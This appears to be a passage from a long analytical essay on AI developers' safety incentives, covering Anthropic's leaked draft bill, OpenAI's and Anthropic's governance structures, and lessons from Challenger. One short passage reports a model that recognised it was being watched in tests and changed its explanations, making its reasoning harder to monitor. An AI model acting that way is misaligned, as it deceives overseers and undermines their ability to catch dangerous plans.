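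The paper by Delaney and colleagues is also more than two years old, and incentives have changed since. It found no papers on multi-agent safety, but in September 2026 Amodei warned that agents working together might be able to seize the whole internet within a year, as CNA reported. It did not list the control of untrusted models among the areas with poor prospects, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI began spending heavily on monitoring its own agents. An accident can turn neglected research into something a company urgently needs, but the work then becomes worth paying for only after the harm has begun.

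Preventing a rare disaster can be worth the cost to the public but not to the firm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer can choose between two projects that cost $100 million each. One makes its agents follow instructions better and brings in $150 million of extra sales. The other makes it harder to use a model to build a biological weapon, and cuts the chance of a $400 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The second project is worth $400 million to the public. But if the firm could lose at most $20 billion in the disaster, the project is worth at most $20 million to the firm. It brings in no sales and may lose some, because a filter that blocks terrorists will also block a few legitimate biologists. A well-informed leader who cared only about the firm would fund the first project and skip the second.

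A single model can also improve on one kind of safety while getting worse on the other. Astra, which did much better on OpenAI's test of computer use, had written reasoning that was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In some of OpenAI's tests, it recognised that someone was watching and changed its explanations. Reasoning that can be monitored matters most to someone trying to catch a dangerous plan. Business customers would quickly notice the improvement in computer use, but they have little reason to pay for easier monitoring.

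### The suspicious version

Some critics agree that safety pays but think much of the benefit comes from talking about it. Rolfes says the leading companies can use their reputation for safety to build a "moat", because investors and chip suppliers come to see them as the safest bet while smaller competitors struggle to grow. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of human extinction also helps companies by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI in war.

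Cheaper competition gives the companies another motive. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American models in September 2026, according to a Mozilla estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Many of the best come from China. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning US policymakers about open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slower pace suspicious, but she believes the companies are worried about safety as well as sales. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of their fears are genuine, but he doesn't want governments to let them form a "safety cartel".

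Conrad Stosz, who used to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests frontier models, says the companies aren't asking it for more oversight. He says they prefer to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. That seems a little unfair to OpenAI, which proposed strengthening the agency in a June 2026 blueprint for federal policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

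The companies have answered the general accusation. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that it had just paused the training of its most advanced models. Her reply is more convincing because a pause costs money, whereas a company hoping to shape the rules would also spend years calling for them. The rules a company asks for when it drafts them itself matter more than either reply.

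### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill on AI safety in autumn 2026, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Much of the draft would have made existing practices compulsory. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, its main provisions would have required developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would have registered with the department and assessed each developer periodically. Developers could have paid the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

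Stopping a model would have been much harder. To get an order, the Commerce Department would have had to:

- show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- trace that risk to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control
- prove that nothing less restrictive would work
- persuade a federal judge, who would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators.

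Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would also have had to consider how an order would harm the developer. According to Wiblin, orders would have lapsed after 45 days unless the department proved its case again. He adds that it was unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the next year would have counted as "present or impending".

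The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of the recent legislation in California, New York and Illinois. Child-safety and civil-rights laws would have survived, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Readers disagreed about whether states could still have halted a dangerous model. Hashim thought the draft took that power away. Wiblin thought the drafters probably meant to remove it, but he noticed that the relevant clause wasn't connected to the part that overrode state law, so states would have kept the power under the text as written.

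These terms were awkward for Anthropic because it had asked for more in June. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. It suggested licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund and assigning them at random, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the government more power to block models than existing proposals in Congress would. The leaked draft had no licensing, and several critics judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July.

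Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was among the milder critics of Anthropic's draft AI bill. thezvi quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and praising its rules on evaluators' access to information. But he also warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, instead attacked the draft's low threshold for counting a model as frontier, which he said could hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

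Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft two days after the leak. He said it put the June proposals into legal language, left out some of what the company wanted, and took its $1 billion and 50-person thresholds from California law. He said some members of Congress would only support a bill that limited state or federal regulation. He also argued that courts should apply a serious test before anyone halts a model. Cimino noted that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which even thezvi called a big improvement on earlier rules. He promised to rewrite the wording on state powers, reconsider the thresholds and find ways to prevent evaluator shopping.

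This evidence gives the moat theory only limited support. The June framework applied only to developers that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exempt most start-ups. Anthropic also didn't ask Congress to shield it from lawsuits. The framework stated that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from liability, and Cimino said that the draft preserved state liability law. A company that wanted only to protect itself would surely have sought more protection from liability.

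A narrower and more accurate criticism is that Anthropic proposed firm rules on disclosures, many of which it already makes, but weak versions of the powers that could stop the company. One would expect this if safety serves a company's interests up to a point and its leaders know roughly where that point is.

Fear of the government could produce much the same draft. After the suspension in June, Anthropic had reason to worry that hostile officials would abuse a broad power to halt models. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might limit the executive's powers for that reason. But someone who distrusts the federal government has reason to leave power with the states, or at least, as Wiblin suggests, to let state attorneys general go to the same federal court. Cimino's point about votes in Congress is a partial answer to this objection, and the FRONTIER Act would override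 many of the same state laws.

In California, Anthropic was proposing something close to Wiblin's idea. On 15 October, the day before the leak, it suggested letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. It also wanted a state-run fund, rather than the developers, to pay evaluators, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Either the company wanted different things from different governments, or its position had changed since it wrote the federal draft.

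Anthropic's position had clearly moved by 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Amodei had outlined federal legislation under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and states could go further than the federal minimum. He also wanted the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait without a law. The shorter wait may partly reflect caution about an untested idea, but if waiting were good for business, the company wouldn't need a law before waiting 60 days.

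## The view that formal control decides

On this view, whoever can appoint, overrule or dismiss the chief executive has a large influence on what the chief executive cares about. Rivals, customers and officials can affect how much a delay in releasing a model harms the company, but somebody still has to approve the delay, and that person generally wants to keep the job. At many listed companies, a chief executive who slowed the business down to protect people outside the company would have to worry about being dismissed by shareholders. Anthropic's outside shareholders can't dismiss Dario Amodei for making the company wait 14 days between models.

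This view would explain why developers with the same rivals and the same laws act differently, since their leaders answer to different people. Competition explains that difference badly. The view would also give reformers something to work on, because founders can write a company's charter even though they can't choose its rivals.

The rule for when delay pays can take in the chief executive's job. Let J be what the job is worth to its holder, q the chance of losing it after shipping too early, and r the chance of losing it after waiting. A chief executive who counts only personal gains and losses waits when

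Δp × L + (q − r) × J > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting would cost a chief executive $10 million in share gains and avoid $2 million in expected personal losses from an accident. Without any threat of dismissal, the chief executive ships, for a net expected gain of $8 million. If keeping the job is worth $100 million, the chief executive waits when shipping carries a chance of dismissal more than eight percentage points higher than waiting does. Even a modest threat of dismissal can outweigh a large gain from shipping, because the job is worth so much more than any one launch. But the chance of being dismissed for waiting matters as much as the chance of being dismissed for shipping. If the people who appoint the chief executive want speed, the wish to keep the job becomes a reason to ship.

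Directors can also choose a chief executive who would be cautious even without the threat of dismissal. This may matter more than the power to dismiss, since a chief executive makes hundreds of decisions that the board never hears about.

People who know these companies well act as though control matters. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders before selling shares to the public, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Elon Musk sued over OpenAI's structure, and two state attorneys general spent months negotiating over it.

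### Ways to change whom leaders answer to

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Directors can spend money on safety if they think it will be profitable in the long run, but shareholders who disagree can replace them.

A nonprofit parent has no shareholders. Its directors have a duty to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them if they abandon it. When a nonprofit controls a company, it appoints the company's directors, so investors who want faster development cannot vote those directors out.

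Becoming a public benefit corporation changes what directors may consider but not who elects them. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted more than this because the legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to put the public first. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance between profit and public benefit wrong, and shareholders often profit when the public is neglected.

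Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, says it was meant to give a group of experts, over time, the power to elect most of the board. Directors who want to keep their seats then have to satisfy people who gain nothing from a higher share price.

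A safety committee of the board has a narrower job. Its few named directors are responsible for asking about hazards, and they may have the power to stop a particular model. The committee can help with a perception gap as well as an agency gap, because it can hear evidence that the chief executive has ignored. But it only works if staff can get that evidence to it.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but left the nonprofit's board in charge. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but got no vote on who sat on that board.

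On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company. The directors had the legal right to do this, but they gave the public and the staff almost no details.

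Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Even Sutskever signed the employees' letter. Many employees had financial reasons as well as loyalty. They held units whose value depended on the company's profits, and OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some at a valuation of about $86 billion.

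By 22 November, five days after dismissing Altman, the board had agreed to take him back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

It's unclear how far safety was the reason for the dismissal. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of its research or its finances. They also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. But OpenAI never published the full report, and Gioino notes that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. Even if the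 dispute wasn't about a particular model, a board can't oversee safety very well when it can't rely on what its chief executive says.

### What the attorneys general changed

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

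The restructuring went through in October 2025. The two attorneys general let it proceed on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
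- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director had to be in the same position.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it makes major changes to its governance.

The condition about shareholders' interests goes well beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. When OpenAI's directors decide whether a model is safe enough, they have to leave shareholders' losses out of C altogether.

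Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the arrangement will hold under pressure. He told Gioino that the present directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, that Altman chose them, and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. Someone who has approved a launch as a company director is unlikely to object to it as a Foundation director. The Foundation held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so an expensive delay would also reduce the money it has for charity.

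Fried thinks OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement matters less than critics fear. In his view, the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety, and the Foundation still has its veto. He is more worried about OpenAI selling shares to the public. If investors won't pay a good price for a company with this structure, he thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

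Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. His lawsuit did not change the new arrangement, but the attorneys general had changed OpenAI's plans without a trial.

### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83 a share and a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale.

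Investors got very little say in the company. The share prospectus describes five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an outsider |
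| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No | After 90 days with fewer than three founders |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No | At the same time as Class F |

The founders control ordinary shareholder votes through a single Class F share, including elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Selling more stock to the public can't dilute that control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders also keeps about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, which brings their total to roughly 61%. Figures in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* imply that they own far less of the company, about a tenth of roughly 17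 billion shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F share.

No founder controls that share alone. The founders vote on how to use it, and if a majority can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. So four founders can decide any ordinary shareholder vote while all seven remain, and two could do so if only three remained.

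For Amodei, this largely removes the fear that shareholders will punish a delay. Investors paid billions for shares knowing that they would have little influence, which counts against the argument that a developer must give investors control to get their money. Lichtenberg points out that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock, so investors often accept such terms. They may do so because they expect the founders to want growth anyway.

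### What the trust can do

The trust can elect a majority of the board and remove the directors it elected. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they elected to block the release, or replace them with directors who would.

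The trust was not using even this power fully on the eve of the listing. In loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the board had seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to the other four, but had filled only three of them since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's directors had all voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei could have released it. (He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, because loops assumes that the power doesn't apply when he has a conflict of interest.)

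The trust also had an empty seat of its own in October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They have run large organisations and know how governments work, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

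The trust elected both members of the board's committee on safety and risk, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. However, Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and governance. The exemption is open to companies in which one shareholder controls the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most seats, so a power meant to keep management in check has made it easier to put a senior manager on that committee.

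### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or end it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concentrates on this weakness, since investors who disliked a cautious board could get rid of the trustees who had elected it. Outsiders couldn't check how large a majority was needed, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and found no way for shareholders to override the trust, so the terms had to be in that agreement.

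On thezvi's reading, the prospectus gives the decisive role to the employees, because the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote through Class E shares, and the number of votes each one has depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore be those who have given up the most money, which should make them less likely to overrule the trust for the sake of the share price. They might still overrule it because they trust their colleagues more than they trust the trustees.

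In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote, but they reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal part in such a decision, so a dispute could be settled by a vote instead of a walkout. But this also lets insiders, including the chief executive, overrule the body that is supposed to oversee them.

This balance is temporary. The Class F and Class E shares lapse once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust will then hold the strongest position. The board will also divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take control quickly. If the trust's share ceased to exist or changed hands, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to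 The Standard.

The trust is therefore weakest while the founders remain, which is also when Anthropic expects to build its most consequential models. Anthropic argues that its founders are unusually well equipped to look after its mission. They may be, but an independent trust is most useful if that judgement is wrong.

### Developers under ordinary control

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no outside body that can put safety ahead of their owners' wishes.

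Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together still hold more than half of Alphabet's votes.

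At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and holds about three-fifths of the shareholder votes. His directors could object to a release or even dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk controls xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, which shows that the status offers little protection when the same person runs and controls the company.

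| Developer | Who normally decides on a release | Who else inside the structure could stop it | Main weakness of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive and senior leaders | The Safety and Security Committee; the company's directors, whom the Foundation can replace | Nearly all Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and senior leaders | A majority of the board, most of whose seats the trust can fill | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
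| Google DeepMind | Leaders of Google DeepMind and Google | Alphabet's chief executive and board | They answer to Alphabet's shareholders, led by Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg and senior leaders | The board, in law | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| xAI | Musk and senior leaders | The board, in law | Musk controls the company that owns xAI |

If Zuckerberg or Musk became convinced that a model was too dangerous, he could also use his control of the company to delay it, without having to fear a shareholder revolt or win over a committee. Ordinary control by a founder thus makes a company's caution depend heavily on one person's beliefs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures are supposed to offer some protection if the person in charge is wrong.

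### When using a power would wreck the company

A legal power constrains leaders only if its holder can use it without destroying the firm. OpenAI's old directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run an AI developer without its staff. In the inequality above, q is the chance that the board dismisses a reckless chief executive and the dismissal lasts. Suppose a board would dismiss a reckless chief executive half the time, but staff and investors would reverse nine out of ten of those dismissals. Then q is 5%, which is too low to deter the chief executive in the example from shipping.

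Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, go further and argue in a paper on AI corporate governance that people who use such powers can achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and those directors chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and its controlled territories. It later spun off its ice cream business.

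Gioino reports that Unilever lost more than a fifth of its market value in the six months after the announcement. The ice cream dispute didn't cause all of that loss, since Unilever also made a failed and unpopular bid for another company's consumer health business in that period. But the directors clearly lost what they had fought for.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. In his account, directors who thought Altman couldn't lead a safe company tried to remove him, and as a result the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left while Altman stayed. Fried and Reiter also note that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, each later founded an AI company without a guardian of this kind.

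These cases show that the danger is real, but there are only two of them. Only three for-profit companies are known to have let guardians overrule investors in this way, and the third, Anthropic, has yet to face a crisis. OpenAI's directors also handled their crisis badly. They had no permanent successor ready and never gave the staff a convincing reason for their decision. Directors who had gathered evidence and won over the senior researchers first might have kept the company together.

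They also used their most drastic power. Every employee has to choose a side when a board dismisses a popular chief executive, but they only have to wait when a single model is halted. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can survive such a halt. The Safety and Security Committee's veto may therefore be easier to use than the Foundation's power to replace the board, although it is formally the smaller power.

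How long a company can afford to hold back a model depends on its bills. Anthropic's shareholders can't vote its directors out, but its suppliers can still demand payment. thezvi puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while its reserves in June and the proceeds of the share sale together came to about $250 billion. The directors could hold back a model for a few months without endangering the company, but if they stopped new models for several years, Anthropic would probably struggle to pay its suppliers.

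Fried thought Anthropic had the better design of the two because investors could end the trust, and trustees who knew this would use their influence moderately and back down before a conflict became ruinous. If thezvi is right about the prospectus, the trustees now have to keep the founders and employees content rather than the investors. That would give them less reason to worry about the share price and more reason to avoid conflict with the people they oversee.

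### Powers that nobody uses

Defenders of formal control can reply that counting dismissals and vetoes misses most of its effect. A chief executive who expects the board to block a release won't propose it. In the example, the chief executive waits if releasing would raise the chance of dismissal by more than eight percentage points, and the board then has no reason to dismiss anyone. If the board's power worked perfectly, the company's history would contain no dismissals or vetoes.

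OpenAI's restructuring is good evidence for this view. The attorneys general had legal standing to challenge the company's plan, and it changed the plan after talking to them, so they never had to sue. If they had sued, a court could have blocked the restructuring and left the company running as before. That may be why their threat was more effective than the old board's.

The reply is harder to apply to Anthropic. According to loops, the company has to notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Trustees could use that time to object, and executives might drop a plan because they expected an objection. But there would also be no public conflict if executives had no fear of the trust. The trust also left a seat empty for months, which doesn't suggest that it was eager to use its majority, though the trustees may have wanted to find the right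 person.

A case in which the trustees opposed a plan that Anthropic's leaders wanted, and the leaders then changed it, would distinguish the two. In October 2026, loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related agreement on voting. Those documents could show when the trustees have a right to object, but only people who were present could say whether an objection has ever changed the company's decision.

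## The view that internal culture decides

Trustees, directors and chief executives can act only on what they know. A warning about a model reaches them only if an engineer thinks it worth writing down and a manager thinks it worth passing on, and somebody has probably shortened it along the way. A leader who thinks more safety work would achieve little may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the information that reached them.

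People who hold this view think that whether leaders see safety as serving their interests depends on the developer's *safety culture*, the shared habits and expectations that determine how its members treat hazards and bad news. In the rule above, culture affects leaders' estimate of Δp. If they are right, the perception gap causes most of the harm, and a stronger board or heavier liability will do little about a danger that leaders have not heard of.

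An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, engineers will notice any such fault, and the news has to pass through four levels of management to reach the chief executive. If each level passes it on 95% of the time, the chief executive hears about 81% of serious faults, and the chance of one after hearing nothing is 2%. If each level passes it on 70% of the time, the chief executive hears about only 24%, and the chance after hearing nothing is still nearly 8%. A chief executive in the second case who hears nothing and wrongly assumes that staff report nearly everything will underestimate the danger almost fourfold.

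### The Challenger launch

The standard example comes from spaceflight. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber rings, which stiffen in the cold.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had worried about this the night before, when freezing weather was forecast. In a conference call with NASA, the American space agency, they recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, were unhappy, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The engineers couldn't prove that the cold was the danger, because gas had leaked past a ring on that coldest flight but also on a flight at 75°F.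 Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and came back to recommend a launch. Marshall's managers didn't tell the two senior officials who gave the final approval about the argument.

The data that could have settled the question already existed. The engineers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, and among those temperature made no obvious difference. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, added the flights without damage. All four flights with rings at 63°F or colder had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from before the accident to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

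So this case, unusually, has a published estimate of Δp. Waiting for a mild afternoon would have cut the chance of disaster by about 11 percentage points, and probably delayed the launch by only a few days. NASA instead lost a crew and a spacecraft, and didn't fly another shuttle for 32 months. Delay would have been far better for NASA, but its managers thought the risk was much lower. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one flight in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster.

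### How a fault becomes acceptable

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that Marshall's managers followed NASA's procedures and believed that the joint was safe. She had started her research suspecting that they knew the danger and gambled, but she abandoned that suspicion and instead had to explain how they had come to believe the joint was safe.

Her best-known answer is the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Damage to a ring first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. Engineers investigated, found in tests that a ring could lose more rubber than this and still seal, and formally accepted the risk. The next flight came back safely, and they came to expect a little damage. They then dealt with worse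 damage in the same way. Each decision was careful and differed only slightly from the one before, so nobody ever had to decide whether to fly with a joint that didn't work as designed. Some of the engineers who objected in 1986 had helped to justify the earlier flights, which made it harder for them to explain why this one was different.

Production pressure also mattered. NASA had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights. The schedule affected what managers regarded as a good enough reason to stop, though Vaughan doesn't think they consciously traded lives for it. By 1986 a good reason had to include numbers. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the joint as well as anyone at Thiokol, couldn't supply them for a temperature at which no shuttle had flown, so his colleagues treated his worry as a feeling.

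Vaughan calls the remaining part of her explanation *structural secrecy*. The engineers working on the joint knew its history in detail. Each higher level of review covered more parts of the shuttle in less depth, so senior officials read that the engineers had examined the damage and accepted the risk. Those officials could end up badly informed without anyone hiding anything.

If Vaughan is right, anyone judging NASA's managers would have found them sincere, and harsher penalties for recklessness wouldn't have changed their minds, because they didn't think they were being reckless.

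### Whether good habits are enough

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that any culture could prevent some accidents. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. Where a system has both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster even if everyone is competent. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling it needed.

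Perrow also thought that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. He saw a conflict in how to run such systems, because tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise.

Researchers at Berkeley pointed to organisations that seemed to manage both. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied aircraft carriers, where young and constantly changing crews land jets on a crowded deck with remarkably few serious accidents. In quiet periods the crews followed rank. When things got busy, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. Later writers on these organisations often tell of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool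 on deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, noted that organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres can't rely on trial and error, since a single error may be catastrophic. These organisations learn from near misses and simulations, and pay heavily for spare capacity. But their staff have a good understanding of the technology they use, while an AI developer's researchers often can't predict how its main product will behave.

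Ron Westrum thought the way an organisation treats bad news was a good guide to the rest of its culture. He described three types of culture in *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004).

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' main concern | Their own power | Rules and departments | The mission |
| People who bring bad news | Leaders punish them | Leaders neglect them | Leaders train them to bring it |
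| Responsibility | People avoid it | People keep to their own area | People share the risks |
| Contact between units | Leaders discourage it | Leaders tolerate it | Leaders encourage it |
| After a failure | The search for a scapegoat | A judgement on who broke the rules | An inquiry into the causes |

The middle column is easy to overlook because it describes nothing scandalous. An employee reports a problem, and a manager thanks them but does nothing more with the report.

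### Robinson's case against OpenAI

David Robinson made the argument about culture in an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he isn't a programmer or a data scientist. His team explained to outsiders what the models could do and how they might be dangerous. That job let him see how OpenAI's teams dealt with risk, but his account is weaker evidence on whether a particular safeguard works.

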